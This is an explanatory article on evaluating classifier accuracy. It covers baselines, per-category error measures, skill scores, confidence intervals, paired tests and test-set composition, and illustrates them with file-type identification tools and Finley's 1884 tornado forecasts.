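# How to Judge Whether a Classifier's Accuracy Is Good: Baselines, Error Rates and the Make-up of the Test Set

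## What a reported accuracy measures

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a spam filter or a program that decides whether a file holds a PDF document or Python code. A learned classifier gets its rule by training on labelled examples, while for older classifiers a programmer wrote the rule by hand. Developers measure both kinds on a test set, which consists of cases that they kept out of training and whose right answers they know. The accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right, and the error rate is one minus the accuracy.

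Suppose a developer reports that a classifier is 99.3 percent accurate. Whether that is impressive depends on facts not included in the figure. If 995 of every 1,000 test cases belong to the same category, a program that ignores its input and always names that category does better, scoring 99.5 percent. If the categories are evenly mixed and the best earlier program scored 90 percent on the same cases, the new one makes about one-fourteenth as many errors. Seven errors in a thousand may be acceptable when sorting a photo album but far too many for a filter that deletes mail. Anyone judging the figure therefore needs a baseline (another method's score on the same cases), a count of the errors by kind, and a description of the cases.

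### Counting the errors

A confusion table shows a classifier's errors, with a row for each true category and a column for each answer the classifier can give. The table below uses invented data for 1,000 files of three types: PDF documents, JavaScript programs, and notes in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple formatting marks.

| True type | Labelled PDF | Labelled JavaScript | Labelled Markdown | Total |
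|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 700 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| JavaScript | 0 | 279 | 1 | 280 |
| Markdown | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 700 | 285 | 15 | 1,000 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 700 + 279 + 14 = 993, so the accuracy is 99.3 percent and the error rate is 0.7 percent. Six of the seven errors are Markdown notes that the classifier labeled as JavaScript, and the test set contains only 20 Markdown notes.

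Two further measures look at one category at a time. Recall is the share of the files truly of a type that the classifier labels as that type. Precision is the share of the files it labels as that type that truly belong there. For any one type, let TP (true positives) be the files of that type with the right label, FN (false negatives) the files of that type with some other label, and FP (false positives) the files of other types that ended up under this label. Then

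$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

For Markdown, TP is 14, FN is 6 and FP is 1, so recall is 14/20, or 70 percent, and precision is 14/15, or 93.3 percent. The classifier is usually right when it predicts Markdown, but it misses almost a third of the Markdown examples.

The F1 score folds the two into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

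A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two ingredients. A classifier with 100 percent precision and 10 percent recall has an ordinary average of 55 percent but an F1 of about 18 percent, so it cannot buy a good score by being excellent at one thing and hopeless at the other. For the Markdown row, F1 is 28/35, or 80 percent. The full set looks like this:

| Type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
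|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JavaScript | 99.6% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Markdown | 70.0% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Average of the three types | 89.9% | 97.1% | 92.9% |

### Averaging over cases or over categories

The bottom row gives the developer a second set of summary figures for the same 1,000 files. Accuracy averages over files, so the 700 PDFs dominate it. The bottom row averages over file types (a "macro" average), so the 20 Markdown notes count as much as the 700 PDFs. The developer can truthfully report either 99.3 percent accuracy or a macro average of 89.9 percent for the same run of the same classifier.

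Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets average recall as an estimate of the chance that the classifier gets a case right when a category is picked at random and the case is then picked at random from that category. Equivalently, it is the accuracy the classifier would have if every category were equally common and its error pattern within each category stayed the same. Plain accuracy depends on how common each category is in the test set. The accuracy of 99.3 is the figure that should matter to someone whose disk is 70 percent PDFs and 2 percent Markdown. Someone who doesn't know what files are coming, or who works mostly with notes, should look at the average recall of 89.9 and then at the Markdown row.

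Averaging recall over categories also has a drawback, because it gives the most weight per case to the categories with the fewest test cases, where recall is measured least precisely. If the classifier had got one more Markdown note right, accuracy would have risen by 0.1 points and average recall by 1.7 points. A test set with the same number of cases in every category avoids this problem, and its accuracy equals its average recall.

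Some papers report a "micro" F1 score, which pools the counts of all categories before applying the formula. When each case has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, as *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) shows, so a paper that lists both has reported the same measurement twice. The two are equal because every mislabelled file is a false negative for its true type and a false positive for the type it was assigned, so the pooled totals of false negatives and false positives must match (seven each in the table).

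The term "macro F1" is ambiguous because two formulas share it. One computes F1 for each category and averages the results, which gives 92.9 percent in this table. The other averages precision and recall across categories first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives 93.3 percent. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the gap can reach 50 percentage points. Two systems with "macro F1" scores a point or two apart may differ only in which formula their developers used.

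### How programs identify file types

File-type identification is a good case for studying reported accuracies, because hand-written tools have done the job for decades and learned tools have recently become an alternative. The task is to identify what kind of data a sequence of bytes holds. A file's name often gives a hint (.pdf, .js), but names get lost when data moves, and an attacker can change them, so programs look at the contents. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the users: code editors that choose a colouring scheme for the text, email providers that forbid executable attachments, and security services that send each file to a scanner built for its type.

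The standard tool on Unix systems is a command named `file`, which dates from 1973. Its manual page, Arch Linux's *FILE(1)*, describes three groups of tests that run in a fixed order until one succeeds. The command first checks with the operating system whether the item is an ordinary file rather than, for example, an empty one or a link. The "magic" tests then look for a characteristic value at a fixed place near the start of the file. A PDF starts with the characters `%PDF-`, and a Windows program starts with the letters `MZ`. If no such value turns up, the command checks whether the file is readable text and tries to guess the language.

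The magic tests come from a large collection of short rules in the software library libmagic. As the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *libmagic*, each rule gives a position in the file, a data type, an expected value and a message. For example, a rule might print a description if the four bytes starting at byte 10, read as a number, equal 256. Rules can nest, so that a match on a general format triggers finer tests for its variants. These rules are fast, and a reader can check by eye why one matched.

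Such rules suit binary formats because many of these formats carry a fixed marker by design, but the rules are not perfect. A text file can happen to begin with `MZ`, and someone who wants to deceive the tool can alter the marker. Modern Word documents, Android apps and Java packages are all Zip archives, so their opening bytes do not distinguish them, and most rule-based tools have to unpack them first.

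Text formats usually have no marker. A Python program begins with whatever its author typed first, and programming languages share many constructs, as Google notes in *Magika* (2024). The `file` command looks for telltale words, such as `struct`, which suggests C. According to its manual, these tests run last because they are less reliable than the others. Fratantonio and colleagues give an example of how brittle they can be. The command recognised a line of JavaScript that set a variable with no spaces around the equals sign, but it labelled a snippet with the spaces "ASCII text", even though the spaces make no difference in JavaScript.

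The difference in difficulty also shows up in learned classifiers. *pico-type* (2026) describes a small neural network that identified the general file format correctly in 100 percent of test cases, but identified which of 24 programming languages a sample was in only 60.3 percent of the time (724 of 1,200). It got 49 of 50 Rust samples right and 3 of 50 Scala samples. The perfect score is less informative because the test cases were synthetic and every format had a fixed signature that a few lines of hand-written rules could have matched. One signature the paper lists is that a JSON file (a common format for structured data) always begins with a curly bracket, though a valid JSON file can also begin with a square one.

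A file identifier's headline figure therefore depends heavily on how many text types the test contains and how finely it divides them. Magika, the learned classifier that Google released in 2024, reached an average F1 of 99 percent over 113 types, of which 70 were binary and 43 text. That test treated JavaScript and its close relative TypeScript as a single type. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) lists more than 200 types and separates JavaScript from TypeScript and C from C++. The project's current page, Google's *Magika*, still gives a figure of about 99 percent, although the task has become harder.

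### Three questions for one number

People tend to use a single accuracy figure to answer three questions: whether the classifier is better than what exists, whether it is good enough for a given use, and whether it has learned what its developers say it has learned. Each question requires different evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

To tell whether a method beats the existing ones, they must be tested on the same cases with the same scoring rule. The absolute level hardly matters, so 70 percent is a fine result where every other method gets 40. The answer also goes out of date as new methods appear. In 2024, the alternatives to Magika were tools like `file`. Two years later, *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, 2026) tested a new classifier for text files with Magika as the only baseline, on the grounds that Magika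 had already far outperformed the older tools.

Whether a classifier is good enough for a use depends on how much harm each error does, which a comparison with another classifier can't show. In a code editor, each of the seven errors in the table would make some text appear in the wrong colours. In a mail filter that blocks scripts, the six misread notes are harmless messages that never arrive, and the one JavaScript file labelled Markdown is a script that gets through. The filter's owner may well mind that one error more than the other six together, but accuracy counts all seven equally. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that the choice of measure should depend on the harm errors do in the application, since the same predictions can look excellent by one measure and inadequate by another. Accuracy may not even be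 the main limit on whether a tool is usable. Nandan and colleagues hold that security uses need very high accuracy because the systems downstream can fail without it, but they add that users may switch off a tool that takes more than a few milliseconds per file.

The claim about learning is the hardest to check, because a score records only whether the answers were right, and the classifier may have reached them in an easier way than the developers intended. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, construct an example with brain recordings from 30 people, using 20 short segments from each. If the segments are shuffled before the split into training and test sets, the classifier scores 97.0 percent. If all of a person's segments stay on one side of the split, it scores 71.0 percent. In the shuffled version, the classifier can do well partly by recognising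 people from the training set, which doesn't help with a new patient. Both percentages are calculated correctly, but the higher one measures performance on an easier task. They are teaching values, so they illustrate the mechanism but not the size of the effect in practice.

In another of their examples, the labels are random, so there is nothing to learn. The classifier still appears to reach 93.3 percent accuracy because the developers chose its input features using all the data, including the test cases. When they choose the features using only the training cases, accuracy drops to 51.7 percent, about what random guessing would achieve.

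The labels can also mislead. Bommarito (2026), in *MimeLens*, compared a new file classifier with Magika on 1,024 files and found it right on 82.9 percent against Magika's 72.2, after allowing for differences in what the two systems call the same type. But the correct answers were taken from libmagic, the rule collection behind `file`, and the new classifier had learned from libmagic's labels while Magika had not. Where libmagic is wrong about a file, a classifier is marked right for repeating the mistake and wrong for giving the true type. Bommarito claims only that the new classifier imitates libmagic better on this set of files, not that it is closer to the true types. The 82.9 percent is directly useful to someone replacing libmagic in a system that expects its labels, but it doesn't show how often the classifier identifies what a file really is.

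## The arithmetic of small error rates and of comparison with a baseline

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. Usually twice a day, he declared whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favoured a tornado in the hours ahead. In July he reported that more than 95 percent of his forecasts had come true. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the three months of results into one table, with forecasts in the rows and what happened in the columns.

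| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out what he called a "serious fallacy". Someone who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent. A rule like this, which always gives the most common answer, is a trivial baseline. Finley's percentage counted a correct "no tornado" as much as a correct "tornado", although tornadoes came on fewer than 2 occasions in 100 and their absence was easy to predict.

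Yet Finley had some ability to predict tornadoes. When he forecast one, it came 28 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent of the time overall and 0.9 percent when he forecast none. He caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a recall of 55 percent, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have caught none. His accuracy suffered because 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms, though a few of those may have been real tornadoes that nobody reported.

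In *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Stephenson (2000) works out what would have happened if Finley had discarded about half of his tornado warnings at random. He would have caught 14 tornadoes instead of 28 and raised 37 false alarms instead of 72, and his accuracy would have risen to 97.4 percent. Any warning with less than an even chance of being right lowers accuracy on average, even if it is fifteen times more likely to be right than a guess.

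Gilbert and two others soon proposed scores on which the "no tornado" rule could not win. Gilbert's first score leaves out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado and divides the hits by all occasions when a tornado occurred or was forecast: 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. His second also allows for luck. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them would have been hits, and subtracting that number from both the numerator and the denominator gives 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he raised a false alarm, which gives 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.355 with a formula that the next part explains.

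Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on all four. Finley's scores range from 0.22 to 0.52, so they show that he did better than chance but not how good he was. Doolittle had little faith in his own figure. He thought averages over such different kinds of forecast were worthless to begin with, and that correcting them for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

### The skill score

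Doolittle's formula is one member of a family of skill scores. A skill score is the share of a baseline's errors that the new method removes:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error rate of the new method}}{\text{error rate of the baseline}}.$$

A method with no errors has a skill of 1, one that errs as often as the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that errs more often has a negative skill. Finley made 72 + 23 = 95 errors and the "no tornado" rule would have made 51, so his skill against that rule is 1 − 95/51, or about −0.86.

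Doolittle used a different baseline, a forecaster who issues as many tornado warnings as Finley but at random. Such a forecaster can expect 1.8 hits, and therefore 98.2 false alarms and 49.2 misses, for a total of 147.4 errors. Finley made 95 errors, so his skill against this baseline is 1 − 95/147.4, or +0.36. Meteorologists call this the Heidke skill score, after a 1926 paper, although Murphy found that Doolittle had published it in 1888. In other fields it is called Cohen's kappa.

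The score changes sign because the random forecaster makes many more errors than the constant one. A random warning of a rare event is nearly always wrong, so about 98 of the random forecaster's 100 warnings are false alarms. Finley's positive score against the random forecaster shows that his warnings coincided with tornadoes more often than luck would explain. But he made more errors in total than the constant forecaster, which is why that score is negative, and someone who only wanted as few wrong forecasts as possible, of either kind, should have ignored his warnings.

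Few people in the path of a tornado would fit that description. Suppose a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, and count the harm from one false alarm as one unit. Relying on Finley then does 72 + 23k units of harm, and relying on "no tornado" does 51k, so Finley does less harm once k exceeds 72/28, or about 2.6. If people can use a warning to save lives, k seems likely to exceed that easily. But that depends on what they can do with a warning that covers a whole district for eight hours, and Stephenson cautions that a forecast can have real skill without being useful to anyone.

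The same arithmetic applies to the classifier with 99.3 percent accuracy, which makes 7 errors per 1,000 cases. The table compares this error rate with three possible baselines.

| Accuracy of the baseline | Baseline's errors per 1,000 | Skill of the 99.3 percent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 88 percent | 120 | 0.94 |
| 98 percent | 20 | 0.65 |
| 99.5 percent | 5 | −0.40 |

A developer could describe the same classifier as making "94 percent fewer errors" using the first comparison or "40 percent more errors" using the last. A skill score is therefore informative only if the baseline is one that somebody might otherwise use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise says that the test score of a language model (an AI system that generates text) usually has no meaning on its own and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores.

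### Ratios, percentage points and log-odds

Skill scores compare error rates as a ratio, which can give a very different impression from a difference in percentage points when accuracy is near 100 percent. Raising accuracy from 98.6 to 99.3 percent, a gain of 0.7 points, halves the errors on 1,000 cases from 14 to 7, so that one occurs every 143 cases on average instead of every 71. The same gain from 60.0 to 60.7 percent removes fewer than 2 percent of the errors, which fall from 400 to 393 and still occur about once every two and a half cases.

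Halving the error rate matters most when a job fails at the first mistake. If a program has to identify 100 files in a row correctly, and its errors are independent of each other, increasing its accuracy from 98.6 to 99.3 percent raises its chance of success from 24 to 50 percent. If its accuracy is 60 percent, the same gain of 0.7 percentage points leaves the chance practically nil.

Error ratios have a blind spot at the other end of the scale. A classifier that goes from 0.7 to 1.4 percent on some very hard task has doubled its correct answers, yet it has removed less than 1 percent of its errors. Log-odds treat both ends alike. The odds of a correct answer are the probability p that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

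$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

As Stephenson notes, the odds against an event are the reciprocal of the odds for it. A classifier with 80 percent accuracy has odds of 4 to 1 of being right and 1 to 4 of being wrong. The logarithms of these odds differ only in sign, so an improvement measured in log odds has the same size whether one counts right answers or errors.

| Change in accuracy | Percentage points | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
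|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.4 percent | 0.7 | 0.7 percent | 0.70 |
| 60.0 to 60.7 percent | 0.7 | 1.8 percent | 0.03 |
| 98.6 to 99.3 percent | 0.7 | 50 percent | 0.70 |

On the log-odds scale, the step from 98.6 to 99.3 percent is about 24 times as large as the step from 60.0 to 60.7. A classifier at 60.0 percent would have to reach 75.1 to improve by as much. Equal steps in log-odds need not be equally hard to achieve, and the scale cannot be used at exactly 0 or 100 percent, where the log-odds are infinite. Above about 95 percent accuracy, it adds little to the error ratio, because the change in log-odds nearly equals the logarithm of that ratio.

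Percentage points are the right unit when every error does the same amount of harm. If a clerk needs five minutes to correct each misfiled document, then seven fewer errors per 1,000 documents save 35 minutes, whether the errors fell from 14 to 7 or from 400 to 393. A firm deciding whether to pay for the better classifier should multiply the reduction in the error rate by the number of documents and the cost of an error. Even a small reduction can save a lot of money if the firm handles millions of documents.

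### Rounding and sampling error

Rounding obscures the error rate more when accuracy is near 100 percent. An accuracy reported as "99 percent" may be anywhere from 98.5 to 99.5 percent, so the error rate may be 0.5 percent or three times that. "60 percent" covers error rates from 39.5 to 40.5 percent, which hardly differ. Magika's error rate could have tripled from one version to the next without changing Google's rounded figure of about 99 percent. Rounding affects comparisons even more. If a paper reports 99 percent for a new method and 98 percent for the baseline, the skill score could be as high as 0.8 (0.5 percent errors against 2.5) or as low as zero (1.5 percent each).

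Reporting one more decimal place solves that problem, but only if the test set is large enough to support it. A classifier that got 993 of 1,000 files right might have got 996 or 988 right on another 1,000 files from the same source. A confidence interval describes this sampling error. If the test were repeated many times, 95 percent of the 95 percent confidence intervals should contain the true accuracy.

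The textbook interval takes the observed accuracy p̂ on n cases and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side, where the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For 993 correct answers out of 1,000, the standard error is 0.26 percentage points and the 95 percent interval runs from 98.8 to 99.8 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to using this formula for small tests. The interval shrinks to zero width as the observed accuracy approaches 100 percent, so a model that answers all 20 questions on a test correctly appears to have no uncertainty in its accuracy. They simulated 80,000 test results with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions per test, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time.

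They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the one that E. B. Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's consists of every true accuracy p for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p instead of from p̂. Solving for p gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

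For 993 correct out of 1,000, the Wilson interval for accuracy runs from 98.6 to 99.7 percent. The corresponding error rates run from 0.34 to 1.44 percent, so the highest is more than four times the lowest. This test can't show whether the classifier errs once in 70 files or once in 290.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the textbook formula adequate for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends it for general use. When accuracy is near 100 percent, however, the number of errors matters more than the number of cases. With a true accuracy of 99.3 percent and 1,000 cases, the expected number of errors is seven, and the textbook interval misses the true accuracy about 9 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for Wilson's. The relative uncertainty of an error rate is roughly two divided by the square root of the number of errors. Estimating a 0.7 percent error rate to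 within a tenth of its value therefore requires nearly 400 errors, or about 55,000 test cases.

A test with no errors needs a separate rule, known as the "rule of three". If the true error rate is e, the chance of classifying n independent cases without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest e that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a perfect score solves (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this e is close to 3/n. A perfect score on 100 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent, much worse than the 0.7 percent of the classifier with 99.3 percent accuracy. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.7 percent, a developer needs a perfect score on about 430 cases.

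A skill score is subject to sampling error in both the classifier's error rate and the baseline's. If the figures in the middle row of the earlier table, 7 errors against 20, came from separate tests of 1,000 cases each, the skill of 0.65 would have a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.85. *Best Practice* (2026), a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science written by government testing bodies from several countries, therefore says baseline figures should also be statistically robust. It also recommends a power analysis when choosing a test, to calculate how small a difference the test could detect.

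### Two methods on the same cases

Fortunately a comparison often needs fewer cases than a precise measurement of either method, provided that both methods face the same cases. Suppose an old classifier gets 986 files right and a new one 993. If each had its own 1,000 files, equally good classifiers would produce a gap of seven or more about one time in eight, because one batch may happen to contain more awkward files. When the files are the same, an awkward batch hurts both. Miller expresses this through the variance of the difference between scores A and B:

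$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The more the two methods agree on which cases are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise that remains.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard tool is McNemar's test. It sorts the cases on which the methods differ into fixes (the old method was wrong and the new one right) and breaks (the reverse). If the methods are equally good, each such case is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. With 8 fixes and 1 break it is

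$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{9}{8} + \binom{9}{9}}{2^9} = \frac{20}{512} \approx 0.039,$$

which falls below the customary threshold of 0.05. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with just this split of eight and one among 20 cases. Among 1,000 cases the p-value would be identical, because the cases on which both methods are right or both wrong don't enter the formula.

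The result can differ even when the headline accuracies are the same. All three rows below show an improvement from 986 to 993 correct out of the same 1,000 files.

| Overlap of the errors | Fixes | Breaks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new classifier makes no new errors | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| It makes one new error | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| The two share no errors | 14 | 7 | 0.19 |

A reader can work this out only if the developers publish their results case by case. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does so for 19 models and reports Wilson intervals and McNemar tests. Arko, Zhao and Metawei (2026), in *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Variational Quantum Circuit Approach*, had not stored the individual answers. Their classifier with a simulated quantum component got 43 of 44 questions right, and the conventional version got 42. They say they could not run McNemar's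 test, and they claim no advantage. The test could not have found a significant difference anyway, because reaching p < 0.05 takes at least six disagreements, even if all of them favour the same method, and two methods with three errors between them can disagree on at most three cases.

Finley and the "no tornado" rule can also be compared in pairs. They disagreed only on the 100 occasions when he forecast a tornado. He was right on 28 of them and the rule on the other 72. If the two were equally accurate and the occasions independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 trials. His eight-hour forecasts for May look better. Of his 10 warnings, 8 came true, and with 6 misses he made 8 errors where the rule would have made 14, a skill of +0.43. But a split of 8 to 2 has a p-value of 0.11, and this is the best of four series, so it is weak evidence that he had learned to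 beat the rule.

The wrong system also often comes out ahead in small tests. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, studied systems that answer questions about long videos from eight selected frames, with evenly spaced frames as the baseline. One elaborate selection method, which also received a transcript of the speech, led the baseline by 6.5 points on 200 questions but by only 1.7 points on the full set of 900. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full set, and in 35.8 percent of them the method scored below the baseline. Tests of that size could reliably detect only differences of 8 to 10 points, while papers in the field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. These systems are far from 99 percent accuracy, so the figures do not apply to file identification, but small gains are hard to detect there too.

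### What an error bar covers

The formulas so far treat every test case as an independent draw. Finley's cases were not independent, because one storm system could decide the outcome in several neighbouring districts on the same day. Nor are 20 brain recordings from one patient or 50 files from one software project. Miller measured the effect on three tests of language models by treating each group of related questions as a single sampling unit. On a test with many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was three times as large as the usual formula gives. It was 1.9 times as large on a test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on another reading test. If a classifier's errors all come from two or three unusual projects, the interval of 98.6 to 99.7 percent is too narrow, possibly by a lot.

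Finley's forecasts are still associated with real tornadoes after this correction. Stephenson compares the odds that Finley had issued a warning when a tornado came (28 to 23) with the odds that he had issued one when none came (72 to 2,680). The first odds are 45 times the second. The logarithm of this odds ratio is 3.81, with a standard error of 0.31. Even if the standard error were three times as large, the ratio would still be well above one. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather-research centre, wrongly gives this ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. The actual odds were 28 to 72.

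Language models can answer the same question differently each time, which adds a source of noise that most classifiers lack. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the noise due to which questions are in the test. For a programming test with 164 questions and models that solve about half of them, he calculates that two models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison becomes significant. Comparing their answers question by question lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating the test is useless, but retraining the classifier can change its score. Arko and colleagues trained their quantum version twice from the same starting weights with different software and training settings, and the two runs scored 43 and 40 out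 of 44, a larger difference than the one they had set out to measure.

Many published error bars leave out some of these sources. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If a standard error is 60 percent too small, the true one is two and a half times as large as the one reported.

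Even a correct interval applies only to a particular population of cases. In *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a classifier always gives the same answer for the same file, its score of 993 correct out of 1,000 has no sampling error as a measure of accuracy on those files. The interval of 98.6 to 99.7 percent is for accuracy on the wider population, and it holds for files that come from the same source in the same proportions.

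## The arithmetic of the test set's mix

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Changing the proportions of a test set changes a classifier's score even if the classifier stays exactly the same. Suppose the N test cases fall into groups, with $n_g$ cases in group g, and the classifier gets a share $a_g$ of that group right. It then gets $n_g a_g$ cases right in each group, and dividing the total by N gives

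$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g w_g a_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g}{N}.$$

A classifier's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on each group of test cases, weighted by each group's share of the test set. The groups can be the categories themselves or any other division, such as easy and hard cases, as long as every case belongs to exactly one group.

In an invented example, a new file classifier correctly identifies 99.9 percent of easy files, such as binary formats with a fixed marker, and 93.9 percent of hard ones, such as short text files. The existing tool identifies 99.8 percent of the easy files and 70 percent of the hard ones. If 10 percent of the test files are hard, the new classifier scores 0.9 × 99.9 + 0.1 × 93.9 = 99.3 percent.

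| Share of hard files | New classifier | Existing tool | Gap in points | Existing tool's errors for each error of the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99.84 | 99.50 | 0.34 | 3.1 |
| 10 percent | 99.30 | 96.82 | 2.48 | 4.5 |
| 50 percent | 96.90 | 84.90 | 12.00 | 4.9 |

Both programs are the same in every row, but the new one's lead grows from a third of a point to 12 points. Its lead is 0.1 points on easy files and 23.9 on hard ones, so its overall lead depends almost entirely on the share of hard files the developers included.

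The ratio of errors changes much less with the mix. The existing tool makes 2 errors for each error of the new classifier on easy files and 4.9 on hard files. The overall ratio is an average of these two, weighted by the new classifier's share of errors on each kind of file, so it stays between 2 and 4.9 whatever the mix. In the middle row, 6.1 of the new classifier's 7 errors per 1,000 files are on hard files, so the ratio is close to 4.9. The skill scores for the three rows are 0.68, 0.78 and 0.79.

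The table also shows why scores from different test sets are not comparable. The existing tool gets 99.50 percent on the easiest mix, and the new classifier gets 99.30 percent on the middle one. Someone who saw these two figures in separate papers would wrongly conclude that the existing tool was better.

### When the mix decides the winner

The new classifier is better on both kinds of file, so it wins whatever the mix. Now give it a rival that gets 99.4 percent of easy files and 97.9 percent of hard ones. With 1 percent hard files, the new classifier leads by 99.84 to 99.39. With 10 percent it is still just ahead, at 99.30 to 99.25, but with 50 percent it loses by 96.90 to 98.65. If one program leads by $d_E$ points on easy files and the other by $d_H$ points on hard files, they tie when the share of hard files is

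$$h^* = \frac{d_E}{d_E + d_H} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 4.0} \approx 11\ \text{percent}.$$

The error ratio doesn't help here, because it passes through 1 at the same point. Whoever assembles the test set determines the winner, possibly without knowing it, by including more or fewer than one hard file in every nine.

With real classifiers, too, one often raises more false alarms while another misses more. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, tested models that look for defects in drone photographs of power lines. One small model never called a defective part normal, although it declined to judge a fifth of the defective parts, and it called 70 percent of the normal parts defective. A larger model of the same family called 63 percent of the defective parts normal but fewer than 1 percent of the normal parts defective.

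Defective parts made up 37.9 percent of that test set because of how the data happened to be split. Reported defect rates on real production lines are ten to a hundred times lower. At 37.9 percent, the small model does less harm than the larger one if a missed defect is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 1 percent, a missed defect would have to be about 109 times as harmful. Both figures assume that declining to judge does no harm. If it does some harm, both thresholds rise, which favours the larger model.

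### Carrying results to another population

Accuracy within a category is that category's recall. A reader who knows each category's recall and its share of their own data can use those shares as the weights in the formula. On a disk with 10 percent PDFs, 40 percent JavaScript and 50 percent Markdown, the earlier classifier of these file types should get 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 99.6 + 0.5 × 70 ≈ 85 percent right, not 99.3 percent.

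Precision depends on the mix, because the false alarms for one category come from the others. On the new disk, every 1,000 files include 500 Markdown notes, and the classifier labels 150 of them JavaScript, along with 399 real JavaScript files. Precision for JavaScript drops from 97.9 to 72.7 percent and F1 from 98.8 to 84.0, although recall is unchanged. Weighting the old F1 scores by the new frequencies gives an average of 89.5 percent, but the correct average is 84.7.

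Fratantonio and colleagues tell prospective users of Magika to estimate its performance by weighting the published result for each file type by how common that type is. This works for recall, but they report F1 scores for each type.

The safe method is to multiply each true category's row in the confusion table by its new share divided by its old share, then recalculate every measure. Opitz applies this scaling to the common summary measures and finds that average recall is the only one that never changes. Even the Matthews correlation coefficient, which researchers often choose because their categories differ in size, changes with the mix. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) illustrates this with a classifier that catches 80 percent of malignant cases and clears 90 percent of benign ones. When the malignant share falls from 50 to 10 percent, the coefficient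 falls from 0.70 to 0.56 and accuracy rises from 85 to 89 percent, even though the classifier has not changed.

This arithmetic assumes what statisticians call label shift, which means that the categories may become more or less common, but the cases within each category look the same in the test set and the new data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows that, for cases in any given true category, a classifier then gives each answer at the same rate as before. For the assumption to hold here, the Markdown notes on the new disk must be as long, as varied and as full of code samples as the 20 in the test.

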